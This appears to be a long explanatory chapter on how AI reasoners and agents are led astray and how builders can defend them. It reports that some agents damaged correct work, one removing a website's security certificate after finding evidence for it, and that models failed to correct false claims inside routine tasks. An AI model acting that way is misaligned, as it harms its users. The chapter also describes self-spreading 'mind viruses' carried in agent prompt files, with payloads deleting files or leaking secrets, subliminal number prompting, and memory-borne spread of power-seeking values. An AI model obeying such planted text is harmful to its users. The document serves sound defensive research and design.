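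Six agents that talk constantly can keep an idea going between them. To test whether an idea could spread through a large network of strangers, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs. Each agent had ten turns, during which the two could exchange messages. Both then lost their memory of the conversation, and the agent that had met the one carrying the idea went on to meet another agent. An idea could therefore survive only in the files an agent kept.

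One of these files, which the agent could edit, became part of the system prompt the next time the agent started. Many real agents have a file like this, which describes their character and goals.

If a carrier passes the idea on in a fraction p of its encounters, the number of carriers grows when each meets more than 1/p new agents. In the experiments, p was roughly 55% for carriers that had stored the idea in the special file, so two encounters each would be enough for growth (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). It was roughly 17% for carriers that had stored the idea in an ordinary file, so they would need six. Most of their failures happened because they overlooked or dismissed the file and talked about something else, without trying to pass the idea on.

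Those figures come from four mind viruses that contained instructions for specific actions, ranging from writing an advertisement for a digital coin to deleting a user's files. All four spread over many encounters among Claude Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Attempts to create a fifth, which would have made agents leak secrets, had some success with Gemini and none with Haiku.

Ideologies were harder to keep intact. Some kept spreading for ten encounters while their content changed. The belief in American dominance turned into a concern for the stability of the agents' own operating system, and a demand for AI rights became a general promise to treat other minds as real. The changes tended to make the ideas more acceptable to the agents, which is reassuring, but the ideas did not become less infectious.

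More capable models were not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action viruses. Even a Sonnet agent that started with the idea in its own instructions refused to spread it, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which never took up the idea of AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to action viruses as the much smaller Claude Haiku. Testing GPT-5.4 only on harmful ideologies would have missed this weakness.

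The ideas spread more when the special file contained only a note that the agent's character was not yet defined. They spread less when agents had coding tasks than when they had nothing to do, mainly because carriers focused on the work and failed to pass the idea on. A strong personality did not protect agents. For example, one agent with instructions to talk like a pirate accepted a mind virus in pirate dialect.

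Agents were more suspicious when they thought they were on a social network. On a simulated one, the researchers' usual approach produced no successful mind virus, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash, but only after they combined an idea with an ordinary computer virus that overwrote the special file.

The real social network for AI agents, Moltbook, seems to have had no successful mind virus either. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 that tried to start one, by around 400 authors. The most prominent attempt came mainly from seven accounts that posted in sync. A few other agents obeyed and reposted the message, but they stopped when the seven accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, perhaps because some of the agents' human owners liked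 it.

### A short warning

The most useful result for a builder is that a short warning stopped the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the special file of the agents that carriers would meet. It said that some agents had caught self-spreading ideas, and it told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. None of the four action viruses spread among agents with this warning, and many of those agents persuaded the carrier to delete the idea from its instructions.

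The researchers then searched for mind viruses that could spread despite the warning. They tried more than 150 over 15 rounds, using the transcripts of failed attempts to improve the next ones, and none spread beyond a single encounter. In rare cases an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the virus on.

This is strong evidence about one kind of attack on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. By the rule of three, no successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 2%, even if future attempts resemble these, and a determined attacker would try different kinds of text. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine a mind virus with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its instructions.

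The warning probably works because it tells agents to look for an explicit request to pass an idea on. Every successful mind virus needed such a request, since agents otherwise forgot to spread it. Unlike general advice to think carefully, the warning describes a specific error and how to respond to it.

It also shows how much knowing about a weakness helps. Other researchers had described self-spreading prompts by 2024, so builders could have guessed that this weakness existed, but nobody knew how well ordinary conversation would spread an ideology. Once someone had described the pattern, an unrefined paragraph from the researchers was enough to block it.

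### Text with no relevant content

Many of the mind viruses used the same vocabulary of resonance, echoes, nodes and persistence, whatever they were about, mostly because the language models that wrote them tend to use it. But when Papadopoulos and colleagues strengthened an internal pattern linked to this vocabulary in two models, those models contacted other agents more often. The pattern may also have included the instruction to spread, so the evidence that the vocabulary itself has this effect is tentative. If it does, it influences models by association rather than by what it states.

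Subliminal prompting, in which a piece of text shifts a model's answers on a subject the text never mentions, is a much clearer case. For example, telling a model to love a certain three-digit number can make it more likely to say its favourite animal is a lion. Nobody fully understands why. The link between a number and an animal differs from model to model and means nothing to a person.

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an influence can spread from one agent to another. The researchers arranged six copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a chain and instructed only the first to favour a number. The first sent a message to the second, which sent one to the third, and so on. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times, and repeated the procedure with 20 conversations. They discarded the conversations, under 1%, in which any agent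 had named the animal.

The influence of the numbers linked to lions weakened along the chain of agents but reached the last one. On average, these numbers made the first agent 427 times as likely as usual to name a lion, and the last agent 3.1 times as likely. The most effective number made them 1,386 and 9.4 times as likely, respectively.

These multiples are less alarming than they sound because the usual rate was very low. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so if the most effective number multiplied the usual rate by 1,386, the usual rate was at most 1/1,386, or about 0.07%. The last agent, at 9.4 times the usual rate, therefore named a lion in at most about 0.7% of its answers.

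Randomly chosen numbers also raised the rate, so part of the effect came from talking about numbers at all. Compared with random numbers, the most effective number made the last agent 6.3 times as likely to name a lion. Weckbecker and colleagues tested ten animals this way. The difference between linked and random numbers was statistically significant for six of them at the fourth agent and for three at the last.

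Another experiment tested truthfulness, since a preference for lions does no harm. Three agents in a chain answered 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, after a conversation about a number that tended to make the model either more or less truthful. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst numbers was 1.8 percentage points for the first agent, 1.5 for the second and 1.3 for the third.

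That effect is small, and the same experiment showed a larger one. The model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly without any prior conversation, but only 70.5% to 74.6% after one, even with the numbers that favoured truthfulness. An irrelevant discussion therefore lowered accuracy by at least 4 points, more than twice the effect of the choice of number. For a builder who wants accurate answers, removing irrelevant conversation would help more than screening out harmful numbers.

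This influence is worrying because it would be hard to notice. A person reading every message would see agents chatting about a number, and a filter for false claims or malicious instructions would find none. The warning that stopped the mind viruses might not help much either, because these agents received only a request of sorts, to share a love of a number, and it had no visible connection with the animals or the misconceptions.

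The experiments used small models that were already old by 2026, and larger ones may behave differently. The links also differ between models, so a number that affects one should not have the same effect on another, and a chain of different models would probably stop the transmission.

Researchers first described this kind of influence in 2025. It is not on any psychologist's list of biases, and it may be the best example so far of an error peculiar to machines. Researchers now know about the general weakness, but not which phrases affect which beliefs. Weckbecker and colleagues found their examples by trying all 1,000 three-digit numbers on each question of interest, but nobody could test every possible phrase against every possible belief.

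### Values that change after training

In all these experiments, someone deliberately planted an idea. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an AI system could finish training with acceptable values and acquire worse ones while in use, even if nobody plants them deliberately.

Developers will probably give AI systems long-term memory, which keeps information from one task to the next, because it is so useful. This might be a store of notes, a shared body of code and messages, or regular retraining on recent events. Suppose that one copy of a system, in some unusual context, decides that its developer treats AI systems badly and leaves a note urging later copies to do something about it. Those copies read the note, and some write their own.

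Long-term aims have an advantage in this process because they give a copy a reason to influence later copies, which a copy that only wants to finish its current task lacks. Memory will therefore tend to fill up with long-term aims. Redwood Research points out that many such aims are dangerous because they give a system a reason to seek power.

Testing before release could easily miss this. Suppose one session in 10,000 produces such a note when the memory starts out empty. A tester who runs 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, but a million sessions after release would produce about 100. The notes die out if each leads to 0.8 further notes on average, but multiply if each leads to 1.2. The tester would also have to measure this average, in a memory that resembled the real one after months of use. Redwood Research doubts that anyone could afford to simulate so long a history.

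The argument is speculative, as Redwood Research acknowledges. When it was published, there were no clear examples, and nobody knew what form long-term memory would take. *Mind Viruses*, published a year later, supports part of it by showing that an idea can survive in an agent's files after the agent has lost its memory of the conversation, and can change what later agents do. But those ideas came from a deliberate search, harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones, and ideologies often lost their original point as they spread. Nobody has yet shown a harmful value arising by itself and taking over a system in this way.

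This danger also arises later than the others. Anchoring, or a weakness for some bad argument, is already present when builders finish a model, even if they don't find it. Even a perfect search at that point would miss a value that later arises from months of accumulated notes, because the value does not exist yet. Redwood Research described this weakness before anyone had observed it, so builders have a chance to watch for it while their systems are in use.

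## Designing a reasoner whose flaws are not all known

Builders who have searched a reasoner carefully will still release it with flaws they have not found, and it may acquire others in use. They need protections that work even when nobody knows which flaw will cause trouble. Four design choices can help, and each has a cost:

| Design choice | What it protects against | Main cost | How a failure would show |
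|---|---|---|---|
| A specific warning or patch | Threats that resemble the one it describes | Someone has to identify each threat first | A new version of the threat succeeds |
| A limit on what an argument alone may change | Persuasive arguments that are wrong | The reasoner also resists true corrections | It keeps an error despite good evidence, or accepts conclusions that contradict each other |
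| A check before irreversible actions | Damage from a false belief, whatever caused the belief | Delay, and work for whoever does the checking | Harm comes from an action that the check did not cover |
| Review by reasoners with different flaws | Errors that the reviewers do not share | More computing and more false alarms | All the reviewers approve something that turns out to be wrong |

### A specific warning or patch

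The easiest protection to add is a warning about one threat, such as the paragraph that stopped mind viruses from spreading among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Such a warning protects only against threats similar to the one it describes, and it may also block harmless requests. For example, an agent that refused every request to do something and pass the request on would ignore a message asking it to install a security update and tell the next agent to do the same.

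An instruction that leaves more to the model's judgment may have hardly any effect. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told the small model Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason. When a user questioned its answers without giving a reason, it abandoned 7.3% of the correct ones, compared with 7.9% without the instruction.

Builders can also patch a model by training it on examples of the threat. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes this kind of training against persuasion. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. A patch that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

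Builders may first learn that a patch has failed when a new version of the threat succeeds after release. To find out sooner, they can ask someone to write 200 variants of the threat and show only half of them to whoever writes the warning. If the warning blocks all 100 of those but only 70 of the others, 70% is the better estimate of the share of new variants it will block.

### A limit on what an argument alone may change

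In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a broader defence. He stops letting arguments change his mind in fields where he cannot tell good ones from bad. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox account of ancient history and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals seemed just as obviously correct when he read them, but the replies to those rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

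He escaped by reading other unorthodox historians. Each made a case that seemed unanswerable, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of these arguments had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to believe the professors of archaeology.

Alexander adds that this is correct by Bayes's theorem. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is not evidence either way. The theorem also covers cases where the reasoner has some ability to tell them apart. Suppose 1% of the arguments for strange conclusions in some field are sound, and the reasoner finds 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones compelling. Then the chance that a compelling argument is sound is

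(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.009 / 0.306 ≈ 3%

Out of 1,000 such arguments, 10 are sound, and the reasoner finds 9 of them compelling. It also finds 297 of the 990 unsound ones compelling. Finding an argument compelling should therefore raise the reasoner's confidence in it from 1% to 3%. Alexander says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, which goes slightly too far. Even if the reasoner found sound and unsound arguments compelling equally often, the chance would stay at 1%, not fall to zero. (A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it is unsound, so these figures are about arguments, not conclusions.)

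The answer depends heavily on where the arguments come from. In a field where half of them are sound, the same reasoner should give a compelling argument a 75% chance of being sound. But suppose an adversary tries out thousands of unsound arguments and sends only those the reasoner finds compelling. If 1% of the arguments the reasoner receives are sound, a compelling one has only a 0.9% chance of being sound, so the reasoner learns almost nothing from finding an argument compelling.

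A designer can build in such a limit by letting an argument prompt an investigation but not a change in conduct. Suppose the reasoner tests a prediction of each compelling argument, and sound arguments pass the test 95% of the time and unsound ones 5%. One pass raises the chance that the argument is sound from 3% to 37%, and a second, independent pass raises it to 92%. A true correction can still change the reasoner's conduct, but it needs evidence beyond its own persuasiveness.

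The drawback is that the reasoner ignores the 9 sound arguments until it has tested them, and it can't always test them. But there are 33 times as many unsound compelling arguments as sound ones, so accepting them all would be worthwhile only if missing a sound one did more than 33 times as much harm as accepting an unsound one. Scott Alexander acknowledges this drawback and is glad that some people never develop his attitude, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

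Several readers thought Alexander gave up too early. One wrote that judging a strange claim isn't so hard, since she could read a paper or two, look at the size of the study and check the arithmetic. Another replied that they knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and believed global warming was a hoax. A third recommended testing arguments against reality, as programmers test software. Alexander answered that the evidence in disputed fields usually lets people choose which of several conflicting studies to believe.

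Builders have an advantage over Alexander, because they can measure how gullible a machine is. They can write pairs of arguments, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, and count how many of each the reasoner finds compelling. His experience with the historians suggests a second test. In separate sessions, a builder can give the reasoner strong arguments for several conclusions that contradict one another. If it accepts more than one, arguments have too much influence on it.

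### Measuring firmness and openness together

A reasoner that never changed its mind would pass every test of resistance to bad arguments, so builders also have to test whether it accepts good corrections. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, asked language models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. If a model's first answer was right, the researchers argued for a wrong one over three turns. If it was wrong, they argued for the right one.

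Most of the models were too easily swayed. After the three turns, GPT-4o had abandoned 51% of its right answers about professional knowledge and corrected 85% of its wrong ones. It changed its answers about safety less often, abandoning 12% of the right ones and correcting only 26% of the wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues then tried to improve the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave one version a prompt telling it to be cautious and to accept only correct information. They trained another to resist misleading arguments, and a third both to resist those and to accept valid corrections. The table gives the percentage of right answers that each version abandoned and of wrong answers that it corrected:

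| Version | Knowledge: abandoned | Knowledge: corrected | Safety: abandoned | Safety: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 99 | 94 | 72 |
| Cautious prompt | 95 | 99 | 81 | 87 |
| Trained to resist | 7 | 14 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Trained to resist and accept | 74 | 89 | 14 | 70 |

The last column shows that the version trained only to resist had almost stopped changing its answers, right or wrong, so its safety results are not as excellent as they look. Balanced training did much better on safety, but the model trained this way still abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers on professional knowledge.

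The good result on safety may also be less general than it looks. The right answer to a safety question is the safe one, so a model could learn to accept any argument for the safer option without judging whether the argument was good. The balanced training raised the model's accuracy on safety questions, measured before any persuasion, from 72% to 89%, which fits this explanation.

People often question an answer without offering an argument at all. Lee tested four small models by replying to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects,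 then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B initially got 66% of its answers right. When questioned, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Questioning a model improves its accuracy if its initial accuracy a is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Here that threshold is 76%. A model that started above 76% with the same two rates would become less accurate, because it would have more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

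The result also depends on how much the model is allowed to write. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look much worse at correcting itself than it is. In a test without reasoning before the answer, Lee also altered the model's internal activity to make it less willing to change its answers. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

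*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method. It has a model mark which words in a prompt are unsupported opinion and which are relevant information, then makes the model pay less attention to the opinion and more to the information. When the user claimed one answer and an accompanying text supported another, the share of answers that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%, and the share that followed the text rose from 44.0% to 58.2%.

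Both firmness and openness improved, but the accompanying texts were false. He and colleagues had altered them to contradict what the model already knew, and counted it as a success when the model followed them. The method may therefore make a model easier to deceive with a false document.

*Resist and Update* (2026) avoids this problem by stating how reliable each informant is. Suppose two answers are equally likely and an informant chooses the second. If the informant is right 80% of the time, the model should raise its probability for that answer from 50% to 80%. If he is right only half the time, the probability should stay at 50%, however insistent he is. The tester therefore knows how far the model should move, even when the same disagreement is evidence in one version of a question and only pressure in another.

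Pressure and evidence are harder to separate in ordinary conversation. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to engineering problems, along with a message insisting that the work was wrong. Even on problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct work between 1.6% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. But the student also said that friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different answer, which would be real evidence if it were true. A model that rejected the work was therefore not necessarily responding to pressure alone, though it could have checked the claim by solving the problem again.

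Models can also be too stubborn. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 with minimal reasoning stood out because it did badly at first and then did not change its answers when given the correct information. Some tests would give the most stubborn model the best score. *FIGS* (2026) criticises one published test, SYCON Bench, because it does not separate giving in from changing an answer for a good reason.

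Small details of a test can also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a test that used two forms of objection. The forms differed both in when they arrived and in whether they named another answer, so either difference could explain a gap in results between them.

### A check between belief and action

A reasoner can be wrong without doing much harm if something stops it before it acts on the error. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's files wrongly concludes that the backups are corrupt and should be deleted. If it has to get approval before deleting anything permanently, the company can discover the mistake while the backups still exist. The check works the same way whether the false belief came from anchoring, a fraudster's argument or a bias that nobody has identified.

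*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without such a check. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent started with correct, finished work that it had either just done itself or taken over. A message then blamed the work for a later problem. The agent had records supporting the work but could not reach the facts that would settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

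In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. An agent found that no replacement was available and recognised that removing the certificate would cut off secure connections, then removed it anyway. The researchers simulated 60 connections to the website to measure the harm. All worked before the change and none worked after it.

In tests of 14 recent models, the worst damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then damage the work. Stronger models often damaged it even after finding the evidence that supported it, so better reasoning about the accusation did not reliably protect the work. Agents also damaged work they had just finished more often than work that came with saved evidence. Having agents save their reasons with each piece of work may therefore help.

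A gate on the agents' actions reduced the harm by 74%, which is the best evidence here that separating belief from action works. But the gate relied on signals from the test itself, so it may do less well in ordinary use, where nobody knows beforehand which work is correct.

The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking all of them would take about 833 hours a day. If only 100 are irreversible, checking just those would take about 8 hours. If only 5 of those 100 rest on an unusual conclusion, checking just those 5 would take 25 minutes.

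Restricting the check to unusual conclusions is risky if the reasoner decides what is unusual. A reasoner persuaded of something absurd might regard it as obvious and skip the check. It is safer to have a separate program select which actions to check by type, such as deletions, large payments and messages to outsiders, and to use unusual conclusions only as a reason for extra checks.

Some harm will still get past the checks. An agent can do serious damage through many small steps that each look reversible. If it gives advice, someone may act on it before anyone checks it. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example when the unusual conclusion is that the building is on fire. Builders can look for failures by reviewing a sample of the actions that went ahead without a check. They can also submit actions they know are harmful and see whether the person checking approves them.

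### Reviewers with different flaws

Another way to catch errors is to have several reasoners review each answer. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a mistake in a textbook that all three learned from. All three then miss the same 5% of errors, and their separate misses hardly ever coincide, so about 5% of errors get past them. That is fifty times as many as with independent reviewers.

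More reviewers who learned from the same textbook would miss the same 5% of errors, but reviewers with less in common would catch some of them. If the shared misses fell to 1%, about 1.1% of errors would get past all three reviewers, even if each still missed 10%.

The Go programs described earlier give some idea of how much different systems' flaws overlap. The ring attack that nearly always beat KataGo won only a few of its games against two other programs, so a different program would have been a useful, though imperfect, reviewer of KataGo's judgments about rings. But nearly every statistician made the same mistake about the hot hand, so a panel of statisticians would have approved it.

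Reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose each of the three wrongly objects to 5% of correct answers. If one objection is enough to block an answer, they will block 14% of the correct ones. Requiring two objections lowers that to 0.7%, but an error then gets through whenever two reviewers miss it. With independent reviewers, that happens 2.8% of the time instead of 0.1%. Blocking an answer after one objection makes more sense for an irreversible payment than for a restaurant recommendation.

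How a builder presents a disagreement to the reviewer matters too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares showing a model two competing answers side by side with presenting the second answer as a user's objection to the model's own. The side-by-side comparison gave the largest net gain in accuracy, 24.6%. A casual but confident objection made models switch answers most often, but the net gain was only 17.1%. A builder can therefore get better reviews by giving the reviewer both answers together, without presenting one as a challenge to the other.

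When all the reviewers agree, an outsider can't tell whether they are right or share a flaw. Builders can estimate how much the reviewers' flaws overlap by planting 1,000 errors and recording who misses each one. If three reviewers each miss 100 and their misses are independent, about one error should escape all three. If 50 escape, the misses have a common cause. But builders can only plant types of error that somebody has thought of, and reviewers may share more of their unknown flaws than of their known ones. Only a check against the facts, such as whether a bridge stood up or a patient recovered, can reveal an error that every reviewer makes.

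### Does a reasoner need to weigh its norms?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks that language models lack something more basic than any of these protections. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that they need a way to detect and settle conflicts between the norms they are supposed to follow. Developers usually train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and sometimes it can't be all three. His argument runs roughly as follows:

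1. Training on people's ratings teaches a model how to respond to particular kinds of prompt.
2. A prompt of an unfamiliar kind can set two norms against each other.
3. The model then follows whichever norm the wording of the prompt makes more prominent, without weighing one against the other.
4. Developers can train it to handle that prompt, but the next unfamiliar one will cause the same problem.

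People often face such conflicts. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may pass a serious accident on the way. She can see, without having been trained on such cases, that her reason to stop is stronger than her reason to go on. Millière accepts that people also fail, especially when tired or in a hurry, but he thinks their ability to deliberate makes them much harder to manipulate.

He sets four requirements for a model. It should detect conflicts between norms even in new situations, judge how much each norm matters there, settle the conflict in a principled way, and act on the result. When he tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, it sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its chain of thought and then gave the harmful answer anyway, which fails the fourth requirement. He saw more promise in a method from OpenAI that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.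 The method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in OpenAI's o1, but o1 still failed against 28% of the most effective attacks in one set of tests.

Those models are now old, but some newer results support his diagnosis. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models, six of them frontier systems, on false claims that they could usually correct when asked directly. When the same claims appeared inside a routine task, the models' correction rates fell by 19% to 90%. Even the rate of a model that corrected 99% of the claims when asked directly fell by 31%. This looks like a conflict between helping with the task and being honest about the mistake, in which the models often put helping first. The agents that removed working parts after finding evidence in favour of those parts also fit Millière's fourth requirement, since they did not act on what they had found.

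Other results count against his claim that patches stay narrow. The paragraph about mind viruses also stopped every new virus that researchers designed to get round it. The method of He and colleagues made a model both firmer and more responsive to information without any deliberation about norms, although somebody had to decide in advance that information should count for more than opinion. The best model in the tutoring test almost never rejected work that it could recognize as correct.

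It is also unclear how much deliberation alone would help. When Lee gave Qwen3-4B more room to reason, it corrected far more of its mistakes but also abandoned slightly more of its right answers. None of these studies tested a model against all four of Millière's requirements. The evidence suggests that he was right about the weakness and that it persists in many 2026 models, but there is much weaker evidence that explicit reasoning about norms would fix it. Until someone shows that it would, builders have good reason to use outside checks on actions as well, because these don't depend on the model acting on its own conclusions.

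### What to document

A claim that a system "resists harmful ideas" means little unless the builder records what the system resisted and how hard anyone tried. Suppose a company has built a reasoner that approves suppliers' invoices. A useful record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Threats tested | False claims of urgency, arguments for skipping a rule, and misleading text in attached documents. Nobody tested the effect of notes that build up over months. |
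| Search effort | Four outside testers spent 200 hours, and a program tried 50,000 prompts. They could read the chain of thought but not the internal numbers. |
| Failures found | Twelve, of three types. The company has fixed ten. After the fixes, 3,000 new attempts produced no further failures, and the system accepted 96% of genuine corrections. |
| Harm if one was missed | Up to £200,000 a year in ordinary use, and £600,000 from one successful fraud. |

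The first row should include the threats that nobody tested, since readers will assume the list is complete. The second should also record who chose the tests and when testing stopped, because a builder who keeps testing until a run shows no flaws will eventually get such a run. The third should include how often the system accepts corrections, so that readers don't mistake stubbornness for resistance to harmful ideas. These entries apply to only one version of the system, and the company has to repeat the tests after further training.

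By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, a system that handles a million invoices a year, averaging £200 each, could make up to 1,000 wrong payments a year, worth about £200,000 in total. This assumes that future invoices resemble the tests.

A fraudster who found a trick that worked reliably could exceed that rate by using it on every invoice until somebody noticed. If he submitted 40 invoices a day for £5,000 each and the company noticed after three days, it would lose 120 × £5,000 = £600,000. The failure rate in testing does not affect this figure, but the limit on payments does. If a person had to approve every payment above £500, the same fraud would cost at most £60,000 in unchecked payments, whatever flaw the fraudster had found.
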